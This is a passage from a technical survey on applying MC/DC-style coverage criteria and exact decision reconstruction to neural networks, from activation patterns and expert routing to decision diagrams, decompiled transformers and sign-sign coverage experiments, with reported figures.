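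For testing, the patterns that real data produces matter more than the total number of patterns. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) studied networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Almost every training example had its own pattern, except in very narrow networks. In MNIST networks with one layer of 40 to 60 neurons, however, more than 80 percent of random inputs repeated a pattern that another random input had already produced.

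The patterns also contain a lot of information about the label. Labeling each image by the images with the most similar patterns was correct for 98.6 to 99.5 percent of MNIST images in five types of network. But this doesn't make them a good set of conditions. If every example has its own pattern, no pattern can have two different outcomes, but a table of outcomes by pattern has about as many rows as there are examples.

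It would also be hard to find independence pairs in existing data. *DeepXplore* compared pairs of MNIST images in a network with 268 neurons. Two images of the same digit each activated about 84 neurons and had 74 of these in common, so about 20 neurons were active for only one of the two. For images of different digits, the number was about 75. A unique-cause pair must differ in only one neuron, so a tester would usually have to construct the pair.

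Counting all the regions of a network is generally impractical. Stargalla and colleagues proved that an exact count is #P-hard even with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), so no efficient method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, it is hard even to determine whether there is more than one region. Published counts may not be comparable, because the literature uses six definitions of a linear region. One small network in the Stargalla paper has seven regions under one definition and three under another.

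### Smooth gates and attention weights

Many current language models use a smooth function instead of ReLU. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies models of this kind, including Qwen3.6 and GLM-4.7-Flash. Each neuron in these models computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u. Its activation is SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ).

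| g | −5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU(g) | −0.03 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.73 | 4.97 |

A negative g therefore doesn't turn the neuron off. A tester could define "on" as g above zero, but the rule doesn't change there, and values just above and below zero have almost the same effect. Another tester might choose −5, below which the gate is nearly closed. Knowing the sign of every g doesn't reduce the network to a linear formula either, so there are no linear regions to test.

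*Attention* is the part of a language model that moves information between *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that make up a text. For each token, the model computes a score for every token it can read from and converts the scores into weights with a function called *softmax*, which raises e to each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights are always positive, so in standard attention every token the model can read from gets some weight. If a token counts as attended when its weight is above 0.2, this example has two attended tokens, but with a cut-off of 0.3 it has one. Because the weights add up to 1, a test can't change one of them by itself.

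### Features from sparse dictionaries

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for more meaningful components with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that they train on the original network's activations. Its encoder converts an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds the results to reconstruct the original vector. Each direction is a candidate feature, and the number it is multiplied by is the feature's strength.

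One common type of feature dictionary keeps only the largest feature values for each input and sets the rest to zero. Each feature is then either active or inactive, but the researcher chooses how many can be active at once. Another dictionary can divide the same activations into different features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating the result as the unique set of features.

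A feature may also mean different things at different activation strengths. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes one feature in a small language model that activated strongly on documentation of Python code and weakly on unrelated kinds of text.

Quirke and colleagues tried to remove this problem by forcing every feature to be 0 or 1. The binary features were easier to interpret on average, but the dictionary reconstructed the activations less accurately, and the language model predicted text less well when they inserted the reconstruction. More of the binary features were also active extremely often, including one on more than half of all tokens, and these tended to be hard to interpret. When they weighted features by how often they were active, the ordinary features scored slightly better on interpretability. They suspect that the information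 in weak activations had moved into the frequent features.

Binary features come closest to passing the fourth question. If later layers read only a reconstruction built from these features, the output would depend only on which features were active. But this would be true only of the modified network, which predicts less accurately than the original.

Features that are easy to interpret don't necessarily matter most to the output. Quirke and colleagues grouped features by interpretability and removed one group at a time. Nearly all the groups had about the same effect on the model's predictions, and only two groups, both of highly interpretable features, had a larger effect.

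### The choice of expert

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces some layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. A *router* scores every expert and selects the k with the highest scores. This selection is much like a branch in a program, because the input determines which experts run and which the model skips.

Each expert is either selected or not, and the model's design fixes k, the number selected. But the score an expert needs to be selected depends on the other experts' scores. If the router selects two of eight experts, there are 28 possible pairs, and adding one expert means dropping another. No test can change whether one expert is selected while holding the other seven fixed, so unique-cause MC/DC is impossible, as it is for strongly coupled conditions in software.

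The selection doesn't determine the output either. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write the output of such a layer as a sum of the selected experts' outputs, each multiplied by a continuous weight derived from that expert's score. Two tokens can therefore use the same experts and get different results.

The selection of experts does affect predictions, however. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compares the router's choice with other selections of the same size by the probability the model assigns, under each, to the next token of a verified solution. The router's choices worked well where the model was confident, but they were uninformative on the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, where better selections existed.

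"The router selected the medical expert" would be a readable condition if each expert handled one subject, but Wang and colleagues argue that routing follows the geometry of the model's internal states. The router computes its scores as weighted sums of a token's internal state, so tokens with similar states get similar experts, although tokens with different states may share experts too. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the router sent the word "apple" to largely the same experts in everyday text and in code, but the overlap shrank in later layers. When different models answered the same question, their experts overlapped by about 60 percent, no more than when the questions were different.

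The token alone doesn't explain which experts the model uses either. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) compares cases in which a model produced the same token and finds that the experts it used still differed with the type of task and the particular problem.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find what each expert responds to. For every expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it, and they grouped all the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 in one cluster, and random assignment would spread them over about 17. An expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters on average in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B, so experts were more coherent than chance but covered many unrelated topics. The method may exaggerate this variety, because it assigns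 each feature to at most one expert and so splits up topics that several experts share.

Zhou and colleagues found clearer specialization in the neurons inside the experts. In six models, they selected the 6.25 percent of neurons that contributed most to each type of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code. Two samples of the same type shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24 percent for samples of different types. The neurons for one type were spread over experts that also served other types, although the router tended to favour the experts that held a disproportionate number of them. An auditor can thus record exactly which experts a model used, but the record doesn't identify a subject or a condition that the model applied.

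Designers can make experts easier to interpret. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes a model in which each expert can add only one fixed direction to the activations, in varying amounts. Even in that model, only 15 percent of the experts specialized in a single recognizable category, such as time, geography or finance.

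## Networks whose decisions can be recovered exactly

Most of the difficulties with on/off conditions disappear if a network's inputs and neurons can take only the values 0 and 1. The size of an activation then gives no extra information, so the conditions alone determine the outcome. Such a network computes a true-or-false function, and software can work out which one.

### Two-valued networks as decision diagrams

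Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, do this for neurons that output 1 if their sum is zero or more and 0 otherwise. One of their example neurons outputs 1 when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

Either A or B is enough to reach the threshold when C is 0, but both are needed when C is 1. The neuron therefore computes (NOT C AND (A OR B)) OR (C AND A AND B), and slightly different weights would give the same function.

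For a whole network, the method has three steps:

1. Turn each neuron into a binary decision diagram.
2. Connect the diagrams in the same way as the neurons. The result is correct but may be hard to analyse.
3. Starting from the inputs, rebuild it as a *sentential decision diagram*, a generalization of the BDD that can be exponentially smaller.

The finished diagram can answer many questions in time proportional to its size, but it may be too large to build. Even a single neuron with n inputs may need about 2^(n/2) nodes. Rounding the weights helps, because a neuron with whole-number weights needs at most about n times the sum of their absolute values. Shi and colleagues tried this with single neurons that distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s in 256-pixel black-and-white images. Accuracy was about 97.8 percent with one digit of precision and 98.6 percent with two. With five digits, all ten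 attempts ran out of memory.

The complete networks in Shi and colleagues' case study take the same 256 pixels as input. Each has 59 neurons, arranged as a 7 × 7 grid, then a 3 × 3 grid, then one output neuron. The researchers trained the networks with a smooth function and then replaced it with the two-valued rule, so each diagram is exact for the modified network. The network for 0s and 1s was 98.74 percent accurate, and its diagram had 5,900 nodes.

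An auditor can use this diagram to check whether a given pixel ever affects the label. A block of pixels near the middle of the image never does. One neuron takes them as input, but the output doesn't depend on that neuron. For any pixel that affects the label, the auditor could obtain an independence pair by fixing the pixel to 1 in one copy of the diagram and to 0 in another, then finding an image for which the copies give different labels. Most pixels can change the label in only one direction, which is the property that lets GCC measure MC/DC with two bits per condition.

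The diagram also shows which pixels are enough to determine a label. For one image of a 0, three white pixels guarantee that the network outputs 0 whatever the other 253 pixels are, so the three mask all the others. Shi and colleagues filled in the rest of the picture to look like a 1, and the network still labelled it 0.

Networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how many pixel changes it takes to alter their labels. Two networks for distinguishing 1s from 2s were 98.18 and 96.93 percent accurate. Averaged over all possible images, it took 11.77 pixel changes to alter the first network's label but only 3.62 to alter the second's. On real test images, the averages were closer, at 4.47 and 2.61.

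### Networks made of logic gates

Some networks need no reconstruction because each unit is already a small decision with two conditions. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to train networks of logic gates such as AND and XOR. Training normally works by small adjustments, but a gate cannot change gradually from an AND to an OR.

*Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes how the method solves this. During training, the gates work with numbers between 0 and 1. For example, AND becomes multiplication, so inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Each unit has a probability for each of the 16 possible two-input gates, and training adjusts these probabilities. After training, each unit keeps only its most probable gate.

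*A Method for Optimizing Connections in Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) trained the connections as well as the gates, and reached 98.19 percent accuracy on MNIST with a single layer of 8,000 gates. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) reached 98.92 percent with two such layers. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) used 61 million gates to reach 86.29 percent on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to classify.

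An auditor can list every gate in these networks exactly, but the gates have no names, and later gates may mask earlier ones. To find out whether a pixel affects the label, the auditor must analyse many gates together, and no known method does this efficiently for every arrangement of gates. Shi and colleagues need their third step for this reason.

### Unfolding a ReLU network into a tree

An exact reconstruction also exists for ReLU networks with ordinary numerical inputs. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, converts a network into a tree of tests on its input:

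1. Test whether the first neuron's sum is above zero, and create a branch for each answer.
2. On every branch, test the next neuron, and continue to the end of the layer.
3. Each branch now has a known on/off pattern. Set the "off" neurons to zero and multiply the remaining weights together, which expresses each neuron in the next layer as a weighted sum of the original inputs. Test those sums in turn.
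4. After the last hidden layer, write the output at each leaf as a linear formula.

For the two-neuron network in the previous section, the tests are x > 0 and x > 1. Testing whether y is above 0.25 at the leaves adds the conditions x > 0.25 and x < 1.75.

Aytekin trained a network with four hidden neurons to compute x² for inputs between −2.5 and 2.5. It uses a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of removing them, but the construction is the same. The full tree has 16 leaves. Many of its paths contradict themselves, for example by requiring x to be both below −1.16 and above 0.32. Five leaves remain:

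| Input | Network's output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

This tree shows that the network hasn't learned the symmetry of x², since it gives 0.88 for −1 and 0.64 for 1. It also shows the network's error outside the training range, where an input of 5 gives 14.52 instead of 25.

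The tree grows too fast for this to work on larger networks. With d hidden neurons it has 2ᵈ leaves before any pruning, so a first layer of 64 neurons alone creates 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 billion billion. A network is compact because its branches share weights, and unfolding it into a tree loses that compactness. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves the equivalence formally and identifies finding and storing all the regions as a challenge. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, use the same equivalence in reverse, training M neurons to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves.

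Removing impossible paths helps mainly when there are few inputs. Aytekin also suggests removing leaves that no training example reaches, but then the tree gives no output for a new input that would reach one of them. The pruned tree may also remain very large, since almost every training image can have its own activation pattern, as He and colleagues found. For smooth activation functions, the equivalence is only formal, because each neuron would need infinitely many branches.

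Even a single path can be useless to a reader. In a network with 96 hidden neurons that classifies MNIST images, a path consists of 96 tests, each comparing a weighted sum of 784 pixels with a threshold. Explaining one label therefore takes about 75,000 coefficients. A reader could check the arithmetic but couldn't match any of the tests to a requirement.

### Rules that cover part of a network

An auditor may only need to know when a network is certain to give a particular output. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, look for rules that guarantee an output property whenever certain neurons are on and others are off. Their cheaper method learns the rules from data:

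1. Run many inputs through the network, recording which neurons in one layer are on and whether the output has the property.
2. Train a decision tree to predict the property from these on/off values.
3. Take each path whose examples all have the property as a candidate rule. The number of examples it covers is its *support*.
4. Ask a solver to prove the rule for every possible input. If the solver finds a counterexample, fix more neurons and try again.

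Their example network has two inputs and two layers of two neurons:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
k1 = ReLU(0.5*h1 - 0.2*h2)
k2 = ReLU(-0.5*h1 + 0.1*h2)
```

It predicts class 1 if k1 is greater than k2. The training data for the tree consists of five inputs:

| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | Class 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1 | on | off | yes |
| 1, 0 | on | on | yes |
| 0, 1 | off | on | no |
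| 4, 3 | on | on | no |
| 1, −1 | on | off | yes |

The second and fourth inputs have the same pattern but different outcomes, so that pattern can't give a rule. The method keeps "h1 on and h2 off", which guarantees class 1 because k1 must be positive and k2 must be zero when h1 is positive and h2 is zero. The rule is sufficient but not necessary, since the input (1, 0) belongs to class 1 without satisfying it.

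Gopinath and colleagues applied the method to a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network has 300 neurons in six layers and chooses between "clear of conflict" and four turns. Their main rule for "clear of conflict" had a support of 109,417 (109,147 in the paper's appendix) out of 384,221 inputs, or 28 percent. The solver could prove the rule only after they strengthened it by fixing 48 of the 50 neurons in the fifth layer. The published support is for the original rule.

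Most rules covered far fewer inputs. The tree for that layer produced 6,084 rules for the five outputs. For a weak left turn, 776 rules covered 3,742 inputs, an average of about five each.

The strengthened rule still made verification faster. The solver took 31 minutes to prove one safety property directly, but 7 minutes in total to prove that the property's inputs satisfy the rule and that the rule guarantees the output. Rules can also reveal masking. From a rule in the second layer, Gopinath and colleagues found that at one distance and pair of angles, the speeds of the two aircraft did not affect the output. Aviation experts confirmed that this was a valid property, which they hadn't known about.

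*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) extends the method to rules with numerical thresholds. Its rule for the digit 5 covered 4,332 MNIST training images, and the solver proved it in 15 seconds. But the rule uses a layer of ten neurons, apparently one per digit, so it does little more than restate that the score for 5 is high and the others are low. The proof also holds only within the ranges of pixel and neuron values found in those images. An on/off rule for the digit 2, one layer earlier, was harder to prove. The solver ruled out six of the nine other digits and ran out of time on the rest.

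They also tried CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. A rule for recognizing when CLIP would classify a car or truck correctly was right for all 277 training images it covered, but for only 67 percent of the test images it covered. The published percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, which is also 67 percent, so the rule added no information.

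### Networks compiled from programs

A proof can show that a rule holds, but not that the rule describes how the network reaches its output. To test whether it does, researchers need networks whose workings they already know. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A researcher can try to recover the program from the weights, as *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) does, and compare the result with the original.

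Compiled weights look unlike trained ones, however, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that compiled transformers often have more layers than they need. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers retrained to have more realistic weights while keeping a known circuit, the set of parts that carries out the task. Each model performs only one task, so an interpretability method that works on these models may not work on a language model, but failure on them is a clear warning about the method.

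*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on this collection with 84 circuits and descriptions of 163 components. It tests whether AI agents can explain what each component does. The agents receive the circuit at the start, so the test doesn't measure whether they could find it themselves.

### Decompiling trained transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) recovers programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way. It first rewrites the whole transformer as a program in a version of RASP. This step is exact if the network's *layer normalization*, which rescales activations, can be replaced by a fixed linear operation.

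The program has a separate variable for each route that information can take through the network. In a model with four attention units per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and the number of lines grows roughly with the square of the number of variables. The program for one four-layer model has 16,201,616 lines.

Huang and colleagues then use interventions to find lines they can remove without much changing the network's answers, and replace learned tables of numbers with simple operations where possible. For the four-layer model, which finds the most frequent character in a string, only three lines remain. These lines compute each character's share of the string, use the shares as scores, and turn the scores into a prediction. Huang and colleagues recovered an equivalent program from a one-layer model for the same task.

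Some of the programs contain recognizable conditions. One network learned which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested up to four deep. Its four-line program allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none are. Huang and colleagues worked out these comparisons by examining one line's outputs for sample inputs, since the program doesn't state them explicitly.

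They count a decompilation as successful if the program and the network make the same predictions on at least 90 percent of inputs. A successful program can therefore disagree with the network on one input in ten. Success depended on whether a network trained on short inputs also worked on longer ones:

| Tasks | Worked on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
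|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

All these networks were small, with at most four layers. Huang and colleagues consider it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, although parts of one might.

Other researchers change the network to make it easier to read. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts programs from a transformer designed for that purpose. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains language models in which most weights are zero. For simple tasks, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predict text about as well. Each circuit was sufficient for its task, and disabling it severely damaged performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that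 many of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. These circuits still work with continuous values, so they don't give an auditor a list of true-or-false conditions.

### Size, exactness and readability

| Reconstruction | Example network | Exact? | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision diagram | 59 neurons, 256 two-valued inputs | yes, for the two-valued version | answers to specific questions |
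| Logic gates | 61 million gates | yes | a complete list of unnamed gates |
| Decision tree | 4 hidden neurons | yes | five short formulas |
| Proved on/off rule | 300 neurons | yes, where the rule applies | a condition on 48 neurons |
| Decompiled program | 4 layers, 4 attention units in each | agrees on at least 90% of inputs | three lines of code |

Whether a result is readable depends on what its variables mean as well as on the size of the network. The tree for x² is readable because its input is a single number with a clear meaning, and the bracket program is readable because its variables count brackets. In the image networks, a single pixel has no meaning that could be used in a requirement. The ACAS Xu rules were just as obscure until Gopinath and colleagues translated them into ranges of distance, angle and speed, which aviation experts could then assess.

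## MC/DC criteria for neurons and what they measure

Most networks are too large to reconstruct exactly. Testers can still measure their coverage, which is a weaker check but doesn't require understanding the network. A tool runs a set of inputs, records the activations and counts how many items on a fixed list the inputs exercised.

*DeepXplore* started this line of work in 2017 with *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test raises above a chosen threshold. It is the counterpart of statement coverage. Later criteria require more of each neuron. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, define the main ones using the range of values that each neuron takes on the training data:

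| Criterion | What the tests must do for each neuron |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | raise it above a threshold |
| Multisection coverage | reach each of k equal sections of its training range |
| Boundary coverage | go above the top of the range and below the bottom |
| Strong activation coverage | go above the top of the range |
| Top-k coverage | make it one of the k most active neurons in its layer |

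These criteria don't measure how one neuron affects another, so they have no equivalent of an independence pair. Sun and colleagues added one, treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions.

### Four kinds of change

A true-or-false condition can only flip, but a neuron can also stay on and take a very different value. So Sun and colleagues define two kinds of change between a pair of inputs. In a *sign change*, the neuron is on for one input and off for the other. In a *value change*, the difference between the neuron's two values passes a test that the developer chooses, such as one value being at least twice the other.

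Combining them gives four criteria. The first word in each name refers to the condition and the second to the decision.

| Criterion | Condition neuron | Decision neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | switches on or off | switches on or off |
| Value-sign | changes value, keeps its sign | switches on or off |
| Sign-value | switches on or off | changes value, keeps its sign |
| Value-value | changes value, keeps its sign | changes value, keeps its sign |

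In all four, every other neuron in the condition's layer must keep its sign.

Sign-sign coverage is the closest to MC/DC. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, write it as a logical formula. Let s(k, i, x) be the on/off state of neuron i in layer k for input x. To cover the pair made of neuron i in layer k and neuron j in the next layer, the tests must include two inputs x and x′ with:

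```
s(k, i, x)   ≠ s(k, i, x′)
s(k+1, j, x) ≠ s(k+1, j, x′)
s(k, h, x)   = s(k, h, x′)   for every other neuron h in layer k
```

Two adjacent layers with m and n neurons have m × n such obligations. The smallest network in the original experiments has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, so there are 67 × 22 = 1,474 obligations between the first and second hidden layers and 22 × 63 = 1,386 between the second and third. In software, a condition belongs to one decision and has one independence obligation, but a neuron has one for every neuron in the next layer.

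Sun and colleagues shortened the list by keeping only the ten conditions with the largest weights for each decision, which reduced the obligations for the first two layers from 1,474 to 220. Coverage and the number of failures found were similar.

Full sign-sign coverage implies full neuron coverage with a threshold of zero, since a neuron that switches must be on for one of the two inputs, but the reverse isn't true.

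### What the transfer leaves out

A tool for compiled code has to work out which branches form a decision. Sun and colleagues skip this step because the network's layers already determine the groups. But an engineer chose those layers, and a different arrangement of layers can compute the same function.

If an engineer replaces one neuron with two identical copies and halves their outgoing weights, the network's output stays the same for every input. But the copies always switch together, so no test can change the sign of one while the other keeps its sign. Every sign-sign obligation that has either copy as its condition becomes impossible to satisfy. Strongly coupled conditions cause the same problem in software, where masking MC/DC often solves it, but sign-sign coverage has no masking version.

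The criterion also holds the signs of the other neurons fixed without holding their values fixed. One of Sun and colleagues' own examples shows how much this matters. In it, a neuron d computes 2a − 7b + c from the three neurons before it, and the tests are these two inputs:

| Input | a | b | c | Sum at d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, on | 0, on | 0, off | 0.8, on |
| (0, −1) | 0, off | 2, on | 0, off | −14, off |

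Neuron b counts as on for the first input because its sum is exactly zero. Only a changes sign in its layer, and d switches off, so the pair counts as covered for a and d. The criterion thus attributes the change in d to a, but b caused it by rising from 0 to 2, which lowered the sum at d by 14. If b had stayed at 0, switching a off would have lowered the sum only to 0, and d would still have counted as on. If a had stayed at 0.4, the change in b alone would have switched d off.

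This can also happen when no sum is exactly zero. Suppose a neuron computes a − b + 1. If a goes from 0.1 to 0 (off) while b goes from 0.5 to 3, the sum falls from 0.6 to −2 and the neuron switches off. If b had stayed at 0.5, the sum would have been 0.5 and the neuron would have stayed on. As in the two-neuron network discussed earlier, the on/off states leave out the input sizes that determine the outcome.

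The value-based criteria cover cases that sign-sign coverage ignores, such as a decision neuron that changes sign when no condition neuron does. In the experiments, however, Sun and colleagues didn't specify the test for a value change in the condition neuron, partly to save time. Value-sign coverage then requires only that the decision neuron changes sign while every neuron in the previous layer keeps its sign. This doesn't single out a condition, so one pair of inputs covers the decision for all its conditions, and the same is true of value-value coverage.

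### Finding the test pairs

Random images rarely meet these requirements, so testers construct the second image of a pair from the first. For networks with a few hundred neurons, Sun and colleagues use *linear programming*, a standard way to find the best solution that satisfies a list of linear constraints:

1. Take a correctly labelled image and record which neurons are on.
2. Choose a condition and a decision that the tests haven't covered yet.
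3. Write down a new pattern in which these two neurons have the opposite sign. The other neurons in the condition's layer and all neurons in earlier layers keep theirs.
4. With this pattern fixed, each neuron's sum up to the decision is a linear formula in the pixels. Ask a solver for the image that fits the pattern while keeping the largest change to any pixel as small as possible.

On three of the test networks, the solver took less than a second on average. Failing to find an image rules out only the pattern in step 3, because another starting image could have a different pattern in the earlier layers. A tester therefore can't tell whether an uncovered obligation is impossible to meet or the search missed a solution.

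Sun, Wu and colleagues built DeepConcolic, a tool that automates the choice in step 2. It runs the existing tests and looks for the condition neuron whose sum is closest to zero, since a small change to the image is most likely to switch that neuron. After solving the linear program, it rejects the new image if it is too far from every image with a known label.

Large networks need a method that takes less computation, so Sun and colleagues use a search that follows the network's *gradient*, which indicates how small changes to each pixel affect the output. The search moves the second image towards or away from the first until the pair meets the requirement or the search reaches its step limit.

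*Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) shows how slow sign-sign coverage can be. It reports a run of DeepConcolic on a network with two convolutional layers that classifies small pictures of clothing. Each linear program typically has more than 100,000 constraints. In ten attempts, which took up to 15 minutes with a commercial solver, the tool generated three tests and reached 0.0034 percent coverage. The first new test raised coverage from zero to 0.00086 percent. If that increase represents one obligation, there are about 116,000 in total, and covering them all at the run's overall rate could take around 300 days.

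DeepConcolic also has a faster gradient-based search that lets several condition neurons change at once. This relaxes the requirement that made the pair resemble an independence pair.

### Finding failures

Researchers usually judge these criteria by the number of *adversarial examples* they produce. An adversarial example is an input very close to one the network classifies correctly, but to which the network gives a different label. Researchers use this closeness in place of a human judgement that the label should be the same.

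Sun and colleagues trained ten fully connected networks on MNIST, each with three to five hidden layers and at least 97 percent accuracy. Across the ten networks, the results were:

| Criterion | Coverage reached | Test pairs that were adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| Value-sign | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
| Sign-value | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| Value-value | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

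Sign-sign coverage exceeded 90 percent on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The largest experiment used 2,000 sampled pairs of neuron groups from VGG16, a network that classifies photographs into 1,000 categories. One group in each pair was the condition and the other was the decision. Between 10.5 and 14.6 percent of the resulting tests were adversarial, depending on the size of the groups. In one, the network labelled a traffic light "lipstick". The condition groups were arbitrary sets of neurons, so covering them provides little information about any recognizable property of the image.

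These figures show that a search guided by the criteria can find failures, but not that the criteria are the reason it finds them. The linear program looks for the smallest possible change to a correctly classified image, so if the label changes, the result is already likely to be an adversarial example. The experiments don't include a comparison search that uses the same effort without a coverage goal.

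DeepConcolic gives a partial comparison, since it applies several criteria within one tool. When it limited the largest change to any pixel, the share of tests that were adversarial was:

| Criterion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% |
| Boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% |

Sign-sign coverage is stricter than plain neuron coverage, but it yielded proportionally fewer failures on both datasets. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the neuron-coverage runs began with one image, while the runs for the other two criteria began with 1,000 and covered only some of the neurons. Sign-sign coverage yielded between 5.8 and 18.9 percent in the earlier MNIST experiments and 0.02 percent here, so the yield evidently depends heavily on the network, the search method and how researchers calculate it.

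A proper baseline comes from Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo*, who tested coverage on language models. They made 10,000 new texts from 1,000 originals by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. In the baseline, they chose these changes at random. In the other runs, they also kept any text that increased coverage and used it as a starting point for more changes. For classification tasks, they counted how many of the 10,000 texts were adversarial:

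| Method | Adversarial texts | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 | not given |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Guided by strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

Neuron coverage alone added 15 failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using all three criteria added 456, or 29 percent more than random changes. In translation and summarization, using all three criteria reduced BLEU, a score based on overlap with a reference text, by 10.65 percent, compared with 7.11 percent for random changes.

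This is the best evidence that coverage can help a search. But the comparison gives both methods the same number of texts, not the same amount of time. The run with all three criteria took more than two hours for the generation tasks, and the paper doesn't report how long the random method took. Random changes don't require computing coverage, so they might have found as many failures in the same total time.

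### Ranking test sets

A tester may also want a coverage score for an existing test set, to use as software teams use a low MC/DC score, as a sign that they should write more tests. A coverage score is useful for this only if better test sets tend to get higher scores.

Usman and colleagues built a tool, DNNCov, that computes 14 scores, including all four MC/DC variants. They first applied it to standard test sets. Three of the networks, all versions of the digit classifier LeNet, received the same 10,000 images:

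| Network | Accuracy | Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | Sign-sign | Value-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 90.6% | 23.8% | 5.8% | 100% |
| LeNet-4 | 89.9% | 59.4% | 44.2% | 67.2% |
| LeNet-5 | 92.8% | 67.1% | 10.6% | 15.2% |

These results give little support for Usman and colleagues' suggestion that developers could use coverage scores to choose between networks, preferring the one with high coverage on most criteria. LeNet-4 had almost eight times the sign-sign coverage of LeNet-1, although the images were identical and its accuracy was slightly lower. The two criteria also rank the networks differently. A percentage from one network therefore can't serve as a pass mark for another.

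They then made controlled changes to test sets of a fixed size and checked whether the scores rose:

| Change to the test set | Scores that rose, out of 14 | Sign-sign coverage |
|---|---|---|
| From one digit class to ten | 11 | 0% throughout |
| From no adversarial images to 10% | 10 | rose from 0% |
| From no backdoor images to 10% | 5 | 0% throughout |

The *backdoor* images contain a small white square. Usman and colleagues trained the network to label any image with this square as a 7, as an attacker might do by tampering with the training data.

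The first row is the strongest case for coverage. A tester could use most of the coverage scores to detect that some sets contained only one or two digits, but couldn't use the network's accuracy, which stayed between 95.9 and 97.5 percent on all the sets. For the other two changes, accuracy fell by about nine percentage points, so a tester with labelled images would have noticed the problem without coverage scores.

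Sign-sign coverage was almost useless in these tests. One reason may be that Usman and colleagues apply the MC/DC variants to groups of neurons. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, a group changes sign only if every neuron in it does, and every neuron outside it must keep its sign. Natural images seldom differ in this way, as the pairs of digits in *DeepXplore* showed. At the other extreme, value-value coverage was 100 percent for all the backdoor sets, including the one with no backdoor images.

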